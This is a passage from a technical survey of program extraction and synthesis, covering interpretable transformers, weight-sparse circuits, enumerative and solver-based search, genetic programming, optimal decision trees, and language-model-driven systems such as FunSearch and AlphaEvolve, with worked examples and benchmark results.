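Multiplying this by −0.56 gives −2.00xy + 0.82x + 0.82y + 0.006. With the remaining terms added, the output is about

0.99x + 0.99y − 2.00xy + 0.006.

Zhang and colleagues simplify this to x + y − 2xy, which is exactly exclusive-or when x and y are bits. The unsimplified version also gives the right answers after rounding:

| Current bit x | Previous bit y | Raw output | Rounded |
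|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.006 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.995 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.995 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.014 | 0 |

Some of the remaining error comes from printing the coefficients to two decimal places. The reported error for this task is only about one millionth.

Not every correct program simplifies so well. The one for a running total modulo 3 also has an accuracy of 1.00. If s is the previous total plus the new number, its code works out to about

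0.90 + 0.155s − 0.66/(s + 0.59) − 0.56/(s − 2.53).

For s = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the formula gives 0, 1, 2, 0 and 1 to within about 0.01. If both numbers are below 3, s can't exceed 4, so the program is correct. But at s = 5 the formula gives about 1.3 instead of 2. It fits the five points it needs but doesn't contain the wrap-around rule, and few readers would guess the task from it.

### What the Discrete Transformer solved

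Zhang and colleagues compared their extracted programs with MIPS, the method for recurrent networks, on 24 tasks with whole-number answers. They added five tasks about continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object.

| Task | Discrete Transformer | MIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 20 whole-number tasks | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Binary addition | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Balanced parentheses | 0.98 | not solved |
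| Binary division by 3 | 0.67 | not solved |
| Motion in a magnetic field | 0.02 | not solved |
| Five continuous tasks | typical error below 0.01 | not applicable |

The continuous tasks go beyond the range of MIPS, which has to turn hidden states into whole numbers or bits. On the whole-number tasks, the two methods are about equal, but the choice of tasks limits what we can conclude from this comparison. MIPS had solved 21 of these 24 tasks but only about half of its own benchmark, so the table omits most of the tasks it failed. Zhang and colleagues also excluded rules that their formula language can't express, such as checking whether a string of bits is a palindrome.

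The cumulative tasks are easier for the Discrete Transformer than for MIPS's recurrent networks, which had to keep a running total in memory. The Discrete Transformer's input includes its earlier outputs, so it only has to learn how to update the latest one. The printed program for a running total adds the current value to the one nine places back. This offset works for an input of ten numbers followed by the outputs so far, but a list of any other length would need a different offset.

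### What the restrictions rule out

Limiting each arithmetic unit to two inputs keeps the formulas short but makes some tasks harder to learn. A small two-layer Discrete Transformer failed to learn the parity of the last three bits, with a typical error of 0.47, hardly better than always answering one half. When Zhang and colleagues let each unit read three numbers, the error fell to about three millionths. Two exclusive-or units in succession could in principle compute the same parity, so training probably failed to find a solution that the network could express. Each head is also designed to copy only one value, so a task that combines information from many positions may need more layers as the input gets longer.

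Transformer Programs have similar drawbacks. Lee and colleagues wrote correct programs by hand using only the permitted operations. Their program for adding n-digit numbers needs n + 2 layers because carries have to pass from one layer to the next. Their ranking program uses a lookup table that grows roughly as N^V for sequences of length N with V possible symbols, or about 262,000 entries when N = 8 and V = 6. Shorter constructions may exist, but these programs give correct answers within a stated range, which shows that a solution can exist even when training fails to find it.

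Restrictions can also steer a network towards a particular algorithm. To find the larger of two neighbouring numbers, the Discrete Transformer normally uses arithmetic. When Zhang and colleagues removed its arithmetic units, an attention head learned to pick the larger number directly. They also changed the formula it learned for a mass on a spring. It usually learned

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ,

where x is the input and y the output. With the last two outputs hidden, it learned yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁. The two are equivalent, as substituting the first formula's own expression for yₜ₋₁ confirms.

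Spare capacity makes the programs longer because several heads or units learn the same thing. For the spring task, a four-layer network produced 96 lines of code. A penalty on large output weights cut this to 34 lines with little loss of accuracy.

### Removing most of the connections

A looser restriction can produce a small language model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers to predict Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They reduced the number they kept over the first half of training, until about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a feature over many parts of the residual stream.

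To find the parts responsible for a behaviour, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when every other node was frozen at its average value. A node is a single neuron or a single channel that a layer reads or writes. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

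The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

In a circuit for closing lists in Python, the model decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, which led to the prediction that the full model would mistake a long enough nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues confirmed that long lists cause this mistake, both in the full sparse model and in dense models of similar ability. This result is better evidence than a small circuit alone, because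 the explanation predicted an error on inputs outside the original task.

The main drawback is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Current chips are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros save little computation. For a given total number of weights, a sparser model has simpler circuits but predicts code less well. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights improves on both counts, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Interpreting each of the three circuits they studied closely also took a researcher about a day.

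### Are the circuits what the model uses?

A search for a small circuit that does a task might find one that works differently from the full model. Gao and colleagues checked for this by removing only the circuit's nodes from the full model, which severely damaged performance. The model therefore needs those nodes, but they may do a different job there than in the circuit. The circuits also fall short of a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which requires that an irrelevant node can take any value seen in training without affecting the result. Freezing the node at its average tests only one value.

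*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced the main results but also presented evidence that the circuits don't reflect the model's real computation. The successful prediction about long lists supports the explanation it was based on, but it isn't evidence that the other circuits are faithful.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided choosing tasks by studying one weight at a time. They had a language model write short Python functions to predict where in a text each weight matters. To test a function, they removed the weight, then restored it only where the function predicted it mattered. The function passed if this recovered at least three quarters of the lost performance and restoring the weight only in the other places recovered at most a quarter.

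The test was whether a short description could predict when a weight matters on fresh text. In OpenAI's sparse model, 15.0% of the sampled nonzero weights reliably passed. In a pair of models with the same design, 9.6% passed in the sparse version and 1.5% in the dense one. Sparsity therefore seems to make individual weights easier to describe, but most nonzero weights still lack a short description, and the successful descriptions don't explain what a weight computes.

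### Search by gradient descent

Training a Transformer Program is closer to direct search than to extraction. Each final setting of the discrete choices translates mechanically into a Python program. Gradient descent therefore searches a space of programs, using mixtures to move between them. *Learning Transformer Programs* similarly describes its goal as making a more interpretable transformer, rather than extracting rules from an existing network.

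The Discrete Transformer combines the two routes. Training determines which numbers go where, but each arithmetic unit is still a small neural network, and symbolic regression has to find its formula afterwards. Weight-sparse transformers fit the definition of extraction better, because people have to find and interpret a circuit after training. This gives them an explanation of one behaviour, which can't replace the model.

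None of this directly explains an existing dense model. In a first attempt to do so, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal states at every layer. In the sparse model, they changed a number that records the type of quotation mark, then used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

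## How does direct search find a program, and how fast does its cost grow?

A direct search that tries every program in its language, shortest first, finds one that fits the examples and shows that no shorter program does. But each additional operation in a program multiplies the number of candidates, so most research on direct search is about how to avoid trying them all.

### Counting the candidates for exclusive-or

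Suppose the language contains the variables x and y, the constants 1 and 2, and the operators +, − and ×. An expression with k operators has k + 1 places for a variable or constant. There are 3^k ways to choose the operators, 4^(k+1) ways to fill the places, and C(k) ways to arrange the parentheses, where C(k) = (2k)!/(k!(k + 1)!) is the k-th Catalan number. The number of expressions is therefore

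C(k) × 3^k × 4^(k+1).

*Learning to Infer Program Sketches* (2019) reports a speed of about 3,000 programs per second for its enumeration. At that speed, trying every expression of a given length would take:

| Operators | Expressions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 0.02 seconds |
| 2 | 1,152 | 0.4 seconds |
| 3 | 34,560 | 12 seconds |
| 4 | 1,161,216 | 6 minutes |
| 10 | about 4.2 × 10¹⁵ | 44,000 years |

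For long expressions, each new operator multiplies the number of possible expressions by nearly 48, so a computer 48 times as fast can search expressions only about one operator longer in the same time.

No expression with two or fewer operators reproduces the four rows of the exclusive-or table. With three operators, the search finds one that does, (x − y) × (x − y). The formula that Zhang and colleagues extracted from their Discrete Transformer, x + y − 2xy, has four operators, so the search stops before reaching it.

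The two formulas agree on bits because a bit equals its own square. Expanding (x − y)² gives x² + y² − 2xy, which equals x + y − 2xy when x and y are 0 or 1. But on the input (2, 0), (x − y)² gives 4 and x + y − 2xy gives 2. Both formulas fit the four rows, so the search returns (x − y)² only because it is shorter. A user who wants the other formula has to supply another example, such as 2 for the input (2, 0), or change the language.

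### Discarding programs that behave alike

Many of these expressions do the same thing. Bottom-up enumeration stores small programs and combines them into larger ones, but keeps only one of any set that is observationally equivalent. Programs are observationally equivalent if they give the same output on every example input. On bits, x × x behaves like x, so the search discards it. On the four rows, the 48 expressions with one operator produce only 22 distinct sets of outputs that the single symbols x, y, 1 and 2 don't already produce.

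Discarding the rest loses no solutions. As *EcoSearch* (2024) argues, a program's output on the examples depends only on the outputs of its parts, so an equivalent part of no greater cost can always replace a discarded one. But the two parts are only guaranteed to agree on the examples. On the four rows, (x − y)² and x + y − 2xy are equivalent, so if a program needed one of them as a part, the search would discard whichever came later, even if the user had intended that one.

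*Just-in-Time Learning for Bottom-Up Enumerative Synthesis* (Barke, Peleg and Polikarpova, 2020) shows how much this pruning helps and where it stops being enough. The example task is to remove angle brackets from a text, using one operation that joins texts and another that replaces the first occurrence of a piece of text. The four smallest programs are the input, the empty text, "<" and ">". Applying either operation once to these programs gives 80 combinations in total, of which only 15 behave differently from any program already stored.

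The order in which programs are tried also affects how long the search takes. A program that removes two opening brackets and one closing bracket has three replacements nested inside one another. When Barke and colleagues ordered programs by depth of nesting, there were about 30 million at the third level, and the search found no solution in 20 minutes. Ordering them by total size meant exploring at most 2,048 programs, and the search found the solution in one second. However, a version that needs six replacements was still unsolved after 20 minutes.

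Their tool, Probe, also learns during the search. If a short program satisfies some of the examples, Probe gives priority to the operations in it. With ten minutes per problem, Probe solved 91 of 140 benchmark problems, compared with 44 for the same kind of search without this guidance.

Top-down enumeration instead starts with an outline of a program and fills in its holes. *Program Synthesis with Best-First Bottom-Up Search* (2023) points out that top-down methods can use only weaker equivalence checks, because a computer can't run an unfinished program. But they can sometimes reject many programs at once. *Automating Pruning in Top-Down Enumeration for Program Synthesis Problems with Monotonic Semantics* (2024) gives the example of a partial program that sets x to 0 and then sets y to something not yet chosen. If x must end up as 7, no choice for y can help, so the search can drop every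 completion of that program.

### Counterexamples and constraint solvers

If there is a full specification, the search can choose its own examples. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis alternates between two steps. A synthesiser proposes a program that fits the examples so far, and a verifier looks for an input on which the program violates the specification. If the verifier finds one, it becomes a new example. Starting with one row of the exclusive-or table, the process could go like this:

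| Newest example | Proposed program | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) gives 1 | y | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) gives 0 | 1 − x | (0, 0) |
| (0, 0) gives 0 | y − x | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) gives 1 | (x − y)² | none |

This saves nothing here because the loop ends up using all four rows. But two 32-bit numbers have 2⁶⁴ possible combinations, and a few well-chosen ones may rule out every wrong program the synthesiser would propose.

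The loop resembles the L* algorithm for extracting a finite state machine from a network, except that the verifier checks against a specification instead of a network. If the verifier can prove correctness, the final program comes with a proof, but *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) notes that some versions of the loop use verifiers that can't.

Both steps often rely on a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. In the original version, the user wrote a "sketch", or partial program, and the solver completed it. A sketch for exclusive-or might be (x ? y) ? (x ? y), with an operator missing at each question mark. There are 27 ways to complete it. When a few choices contradict each other, the solver rules out every completion that contains them, so it doesn't have to try all 27 one at a time. To verify a program, the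 solver looks for an input on which the program violates the specification, and reports if none exists.

Solvers and enumerators have trouble with constants that the problem doesn't supply, according to *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020). They would struggle to find a number like the 3.57 in the Discrete Transformer's code.

Solvers can also return programs that fit the examples but are needlessly long or wrong on other inputs. *SyGuS Techniques in the Core of an SMT Solver* (2017) describes a technique that, given only examples, returns a table of those inputs and outputs even when a formula as short as x + 1 would fit. Barke and colleagues saw a similar problem in CVC4, the winner of a 2019 synthesis competition. CVC4 solved more of their benchmarks than Probe, but its programs were nine times as large on average. On the few problems with extra test data, CVC4's programs were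 right on 68% of unseen cases, compared with 100% for Probe's.

### Genetic programming

Genetic programming searches without a fixed order. Virgolin and Pissis (2022), in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*, credit John Koza with pioneering the method and describe how it works. It starts with a population of random programs and makes new ones by crossover, which puts part of one program into another, and mutation, which changes part of a program at random. It then runs the new programs on the examples and tends to keep the ones that score best.

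For exclusive-or, both x − y and (x − y) × x get three of the four rows right. Replacing the final x in (x − y) × x with x − y gives (x − y)², which gets all four right. The method depends on partly correct programs containing useful parts, as these two do. When they don't, the scores provide little guidance.

Success varies from run to run. In *Lexicase Selection at Scale* (2022), 43 of 50 runs solved a problem about mirror-image lists, but only 20 of 50 solved one about locating the last zero in a list. Both problems come from a benchmark suite based on introductory programming textbooks. A failed run doesn't show that no solution exists, because the method doesn't systematically search the programs in the language.

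*Using Program Synthesis for Program Analysis* (2015) adds some rigour to genetic programming by using it inside a counterexample loop, where a verifier checks the candidate programs it proposes. Some newer systems have a language model propose changes to programs instead of making them at random.

### Learning a library

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes the difficulty of search as roughly breadth to the power of depth, where depth is the size of the program and breadth is the number of plausible choices at each point. The DreamCoder system reduces depth by adding useful functions to the language. This increases breadth, so the system also trains a neural network to predict which functions a new task is likely to need.

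It repeats three phases:

- While "awake", it searches for programs that solve a set of training tasks, trying those that the network ranks highest first.
- In the "abstraction" phase, it rewrites the solutions to reveal common parts and adds a part to the library if doing so makes the library and the solutions shorter in total.
- In the "dreaming" phase, it trains the network on solved tasks and on new tasks made by running random programs from the library.

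Programs need to be rewritten because their common parts aren't always visible. A program that doubles every number in a list may look quite different from one that subtracts 1 from every number, although both apply an operation to each element. DreamCoder found this shared pattern among about 10¹⁴ possible rewritings, using a compact data structure to avoid listing them all.

Sorting a list shows how the library builds up. DreamCoder first learned a function that filters a list, then used it to find the largest element, then the n-th largest. Its sorting program takes the n-th largest number for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The program has five function calls when written with the learned library, and DreamCoder found it in under ten minutes. The same program has 32 calls in the original language, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to find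 it.

DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems before learning and 79.6% afterwards, with a limit of ten minutes per problem. Learning typically takes around a day on 20 to 100 processors. It also needs a collection of related tasks, usually 100 to 200, including some easy enough to solve at the start. A person with a single hard problem may have nothing to build a library from.

### What is known about the difficulty

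No procedure can solve every synthesis problem if the language has loops. Kim (2024), in *Program Synthesis is Σ⁰₃-Complete*, ranks the problem in the arithmetical hierarchy, which classifies questions by how often they alternate between "there exists" and "for every". The synthesis question has three such layers, since it is whether there exists a program such that, for every input, there exists a number of steps after which the program stops with a correct answer. Even if any program could be verified instantly, a search would find a solution if one existed but might run forever if none did.

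Restricting the problem to a finite set of examples makes it easier, reducing it to Σ⁰₁-complete, the same class as the halting problem (deciding whether a given program ever stops). A search can confirm that a solution exists, but no general method can always confirm that none does.

These obstacles disappear if the language has no loops and the programs have a maximum length, because a search can then try them all. The remaining difficulty is how long the search takes. Virgolin and Pissis proved that symbolic regression is NP-hard, so a fast exact method for it would also yield one for each of a large class of famous problems that nobody knows how to solve exactly and quickly.

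Their proof uses a problem already known to be NP-complete, deciding whether copies of the numbers in a given list can add up to a given target. Suppose the only operator is +, and the data consist of a single point with inputs 6, 9 and 20 and output 44. A formula fits if it adds copies of the inputs to make 44, as 20 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 does. If the output is 43, no formula fits. Finding the best formula would reveal whether such a sum exists, so it must be at least as hard as the original problem. *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (2024) objects that an earlier proof used expressions too simple to represent formulas such as sin(x² + 2x³), and offers a proof that covers richer ones.

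Finding the best decision tree is hard in the same sense. *RS-ORT* (2025) cites Hyafil and Rivest's 1976 result that constructing optimal binary decision trees is NP-complete. All of these results concern worst cases, so they do not rule out methods that work well on the problems people have in practice.

### Neural networks as guides

One such method is NEAR, which Shah, Zhan and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics*. It uses neural networks to estimate which unfinished programs are worth completing. Its programs have a structure α, such as an if-then-else with two formulas inside it, and adjustable numbers θ. NEAR tries to minimise

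s(α) + ζ(α, θ),

where s(α) adds up a fixed cost for each grammar rule used to build the program and ζ(α, θ) is its prediction error.

The search starts with a single hole, and each step fills a hole with a rule of the language, which may create new holes. To evaluate a partial program u, NEAR puts a neural network in each remaining hole, then trains these networks and the program's parameters together by gradient descent. The error left after training, h(u), estimates how well the program could do once finished.

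NEAR combines this estimate with A*, a standard search method that ranks each partial program by

f(u) = g(u) + h(u),

where g(u) is the cost of the rules used so far. A* always extends the partial program with the lowest f and stops when a finished program has the lowest. For example, suppose partial program A scores 0.23 and B scores 0.37. If extending A leads to a finished program with a total of 0.30, the search can stop without extending B.

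Ignoring B is safe only if h doesn't overestimate the cost of finishing B. Shah and colleagues argue that a sufficiently flexible network can imitate any code that might fill the hole, so the network's error should be no higher than the best code's. The estimate also leaves out the cost of the rules still to come, which lowers it further. If h overestimates by at most ε, A* returns a program whose total is within ε of the best possible.

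The reported experiments don't have this guarantee. To save time, Shah and colleagues limited how many partial programs the search kept (eight for the mouse data) and how many ways it could extend each one, which they acknowledge sacrifices completeness. The networks also had to be neither too weak nor too strong. A weak network can make a good partial program look bad, while one that always reaches nearly zero error makes every partial program look equally promising.

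The NEAR experiments used tracking data from animals and athletes. The two mouse tasks were to recognise sniffing and to recognise frames with no behaviour of interest. The fly data had seven kinds of action, and the basketball task was to identify which player had the ball. The table gives F1 scores averaged over three runs. An F1 score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases detected.

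| Method | Mice: sniffing | Mice: other | Flies | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-down enumeration | 0.221 | 0.762 | 0.863 | 0.857 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 0.338 | 0.749 | 0.857 | 0.729 |
| Genetic search | 0.181 | 0.768 | 0.868 | 0.853 |
| NEAR with A* | 0.369 | 0.764 | 0.885 | 0.918 |
| NEAR with branch-and-bound | 0.446 | 0.768 | 0.892 | 0.903 |
| Recurrent network | 0.481 | 0.785 | 0.964 | 0.950 |

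NEAR's better version beat the other searches on three tasks and tied on the fourth, but the recurrent network did better on all four. The sniffing scores are the least certain. NEAR with A* had a standard deviation of 0.114 on that task, much larger than its 0.031 lead over Monte Carlo tree search.

The basketball program adds a linear function of the players' positions to a linear function of the ball's position, then squares the sum, so it has the same form as (x − y)². Shah and colleagues interpret this as measuring the distance between the players and the ball. The program was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 94.5% for the recurrent network.

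A weight λ controls how strongly the search prefers simple programs, by changing the quantity to minimise to

λs(α) + ζ(α, θ).

With λ = 8, the search found a sniffing program of depth 2 with an F1 score of 0.22. It classifies the mice as sniffing if the intruder is near the right side of the cage and both animals are near the bottom. The rule is easy to read, but it describes where sniffing tended to happen rather than what it looks like. With λ = 1, the search found a program of depth 8 that also uses speed and distance. It scored 0.46, close to the network's 0.48, but Shah and colleagues found it harder to interpret.

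### Decision trees with a proof of optimality

Search can find a readable decision tree and prove that no tree within the same size limit fits the training data better. A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions and gives a prediction at the end of each branch. Older methods such as CART choose one question at a time, always picking the one that brings the greatest immediate improvement.

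Exclusive-or shows why that can fail. Always predicting 0 gets two of the four rows wrong. A tree that tests only x or only y also gets two wrong, so neither test seems useful. But a tree that tests x and then y gets every row right.

An optimal method compares whole trees. Let V(B, d) be the smallest number of errors on a set of rows B that a tree with at most d levels of questions can make. Let Leaf(B) be the number of errors from giving all of B the same prediction. Then V(B, 0) = Leaf(B), and for larger d

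V(B, d) = min{Leaf(B), min over f of [V(B₀(f), d − 1) + V(B₁(f), d − 1)]},

where question f splits B into B₀(f) and B₁(f). For exclusive-or, this gives V = 2 with one level and V = 0 with two. The calculation covers every possible tree, so it also proves that one level of questions can't do better than two errors.

Finding an optimal decision tree is easier than general program search because the best tree for one side of a split doesn't depend on the other side. Solvers also store the answers to subproblems that recur, and they skip a branch of the search once a lower bound on its errors shows that it can't beat the best tree found so far. When no branches remain, the solver has proved that its best tree is optimal.

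Sparse methods also charge a penalty for each leaf, so a tree grows only where the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty. *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020) compares trees with 16 leaves on a tic-tac-toe dataset. The tree from its method, GOSDT, was 90.9% accurate, compared with 86.9% and 82.4% for trees from two other solvers. The least accurate tree wasted some of its leaves by repeating earlier questions.

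A tree is proved optimal only for the training data, the available questions and the chosen size limit, so it can still do worse than another tree on new data. In *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction*, Tu and Fan (2026) found that deeper trees fitted the training data better, but accuracy on new data peaked at a depth of three to five levels, depending on the dataset.

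### Current limits on size

Tu and Fan's experiments also show how quickly exact tree search becomes impractical as trees get deeper. They used five datasets with about 10,000 to 786,000 records and 230 to 758 yes-or-no features, and limited each run to ten minutes. STreeD, an exact solver, took a median of 7 seconds at depth 2 and 98 seconds at depth 3. At depth 4, the median run hit the time limit, and at depths 5 to 7 the solver ran out of time or memory without returning a tree.

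With q features and a maximum depth of D, the number of subproblems can grow as (2q)^D. For 230 features, each extra level can therefore multiply the work by up to 460, although solvers skip much of it. Tu and Fan's method considers only 20 features at a time and replaces some of them between rounds. It returned trees at every depth up to 7, with a median time of 224 seconds at depth 7. However, it can prove only that a tree is the best for the 20 features in use. For depths 2 to 4, its training accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of STreeD's in 60 of 75 comparisons.

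Searches for decision trees can also run much faster if they give up part of the proof that the tree is optimal. SPLIT, the method in *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025), optimises the upper levels of a tree and builds the lower ones greedily. On a bicycle-rental dataset, SPLIT took about 10 seconds and GOSDT took about 1,000, with similar results on test data.

*GPU-Accelerated Synthesis of Mixed-Boolean Arithmetic* (Bathie, Mouillon and Fijalkow, 2026) measures how large a formula enumeration can find on graphics processors, which can test thousands of candidates at once. The formulas combine arithmetic with bitwise logic on 32-bit numbers. A formula's size is its number of operators and variables, so (x − y) × (x − y) has size 7.

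At this scale, discarding equivalent programs takes too much memory, because the search has to store each distinct behaviour it finds. Ten examples with 32-bit outputs allow 2³²⁰ different behaviours, far too many to store. With five variables, there are 439 million candidate programs of size 10. One method kept only the 7.4% with distinct behaviours, which took up 2.1 gigabytes. The number of candidates grows faster than this pruning can reduce it, and the method exhausted the processor's memory at size 11.

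Bathie and colleagues' tool, SIMBA, numbers every formula of a given size. Each of the processor's threads reconstructs one formula from its number, tests it and discards it. This repeats some work but uses hardly any memory. With a limit of 60 seconds, SIMBA solved nearly all problems up to size 11 and some up to size 16. Neither SIMBA nor the two solvers Bathie and colleagues compared it with solved any problem larger than size 16. A formula of size 15 that uses only two-input operators has seven of them.

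## What changes when a language model proposes the programs?

A language model trained on human code can write a complete, plausible program in one go, so a search no longer has to build every candidate from single symbols. The exhaustive searches in the previous section got no further than formulas of about 16 symbols, but a language model can work on programs with hundreds of lines. Because a plausible program may still be wrong, these systems pair the model with an evaluator, ordinary code that runs each program and scores the result.

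The model and the evaluator work in a loop:

1. A person writes the evaluator and a simple starting program.
2. The system picks a few high-scoring programs from its collection and puts them in the model's prompt.
3. The model writes a new program or edits an old one.
4. The evaluator scores the new program, and the system adds it to the collection.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat from a hundred to a million times. This is genetic programming with a language model in place of random crossover and mutation.

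### FunSearch and cap sets

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) introduced FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. One problem they gave it was to find large cap sets. A cap set is a collection of lists of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to zero in every position modulo 3. For n = 2, the lists 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. Adding 02 would break the rule, because 00, 01 and 02 add up to 03, which is 00 modulo 3.

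The researchers wrote most of the program. The program starts with an empty set and keeps adding the list with the highest priority that doesn't complete a forbidden triple. The language model wrote only the function that assigns the priorities. Each prompt contained two earlier versions of that function, the worse one first, and ended with the header of a third for the model to complete.

The starting function gave every list the same priority. If the program takes the lists in numerical order, it keeps exactly those that contain no 2, because any list with a 2 completes a forbidden triple with two earlier lists, one with every 2 replaced by 0 and the other with every 2 replaced by 1. For n = 8, that makes 2⁸ = 256 lists. FunSearch found a priority function that gives 512, more than any cap set previously known in eight dimensions.

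Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose a fast model over a better one and report that their results took around a million samples in total. Only 4 of 140 experiments found the set of 512.

Reading a program led to a better result on a related problem. The largest cap sets grow roughly like Cⁿ, and mathematicians knew only that C lies between 2.2180 and 2.756. FunSearch raised the lower bound to 2.2184. The researchers noticed that its priority function treated certain groups of positions alike, so they restricted the search to solutions with that symmetry, which raised the bound to 2.2202.

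### AlphaEvolve and its successors

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch. It uses stronger language models, which propose edits to existing code, and the prompt can include earlier programs with their scores, equations or research papers. Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it changes | one function, up to 10–20 lines | a whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
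| Samples from the language model | millions | thousands are enough |
| Time to evaluate one program | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many processors |

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 64 for the school method. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Splitting 4-by-4 matrices into 2-by-2 blocks and using his method on the blocks, then again within them, takes 7² = 49 multiplications. Some procedures already used fewer than 49, but unlike the new one, they can't be extended to larger matrices. A computer can divide a large matrix into a 4-by-4 grid of blocks and apply the new procedure again inside each block, saving about 2% of the multiplications at each level compared with Strassen's method.

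AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for multiplication procedures by gradient descent, rather than improving a procedure directly. Over 15 successful edits, the language models changed the program's loss function, its starting values and the way it added noise. The evaluator rounded the program's results to the nearest whole or half number so that the resulting procedure would be exact.

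In December 2025, Google announced a release of AlphaEvolve on its cloud service (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*). There are also open-source systems of the same kind, and *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that one of them matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four such systems on 16 tasks. Each run had 100 rounds, and the runs made 18,400 calls to language models in total. The most common edit only adjusted numerical constants, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to improve its score. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the run.

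Programs that scored higher on public tests sometimes did worse on hidden ones. On one programming-contest problem, the program from the system ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests, while the program from OpenEvolve, another system, gained 1,606. Two of the four systems overfitted in this way on at least 30% of the contest problems that Pelleriti and colleagues rescored.

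The evaluator therefore needs the most care, and writing it can take longer than running the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve, reports that the experts spent many months discovering constraints they had not stated and adjusting the scoring to guide the system towards valid solutions.

### Answering directly or writing a program

In *The Price of an Explanation*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of requiring a program when an answer alone would do. They used the 120 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about coloured grids. Each task gives a few pairs of input and output grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to new inputs. In one task, the rule is to recolour every plus-shaped yellow cluster light blue.

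The language model Gemini 3.5 Flash either drew the output grid for a task directly or wrote a program in a domain-specific language of 91 functions to produce it. The researchers built this language from the benchmark's training tasks without looking at the evaluation tasks. They ran each program on the task's demonstrations and preferred programs that reproduced more of them. In some runs, they also used genetic programming to vary the model's programs.

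| | Tasks solved, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Direct answers | 93 |
| Best method that supplies a program | 68 |
| Direct answers only | 28 |
| Programs only | 7 |

Direct answering used more calls to the model, averaging 16.7 per task, while the program methods could use at most 16 and often used fewer. The restricted language also accounts for part of the gap. When the researchers added runs in which the model wrote ordinary Python, there were still 21 tasks that direct answering solved and no program method did.

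The model rarely failed because it couldn't find a program that fitted the demonstrations. The program methods found one on 106 tasks, more than direct answering solved. But they solved at most 68 of these, so on at least 38 tasks the fitting program didn't lead to the right answer. The exclusive-or task showed the same ambiguity on a small scale, where several rules fit the same rows.

Most of this loss came from tasks where the model wrote no correct program, rather than from poor selection. With 16 samples per task, the model wrote a fitting program on 102 to 106 tasks. It wrote one that was also right on the test inputs for only 71 or 72 of those, and 61 to 64 were solved after the selection rule was applied. A perfect selection rule would have solved about ten more tasks, while more than thirty had no correct program to select.

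### What checking saves, and what evolution adds

Programs do have a practical advantage, because a computer can test them on the demonstrations before anyone knows the right answer. ARC allows two attempts at each test input, so Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues stopped calling the model as soon as they had two programs that fitted every demonstration but gave different answers on the test input.

| Maximum calls per task | Calls saved by sampling | Calls saved by sampling and evolution |
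|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 15% |
| 8 | 23% | 36% |
| 16 | 38% | 49% |

At 16 calls, sampling scored 66.3 with or without early stopping. These scores give partial credit for tasks with several test inputs. Stopping at the first fitting program saved 73% of the calls but lowered the score to 56.0, because that program was often wrong. Direct answering has no comparable test, since the demonstrations can't be used to check whether a new grid is right.

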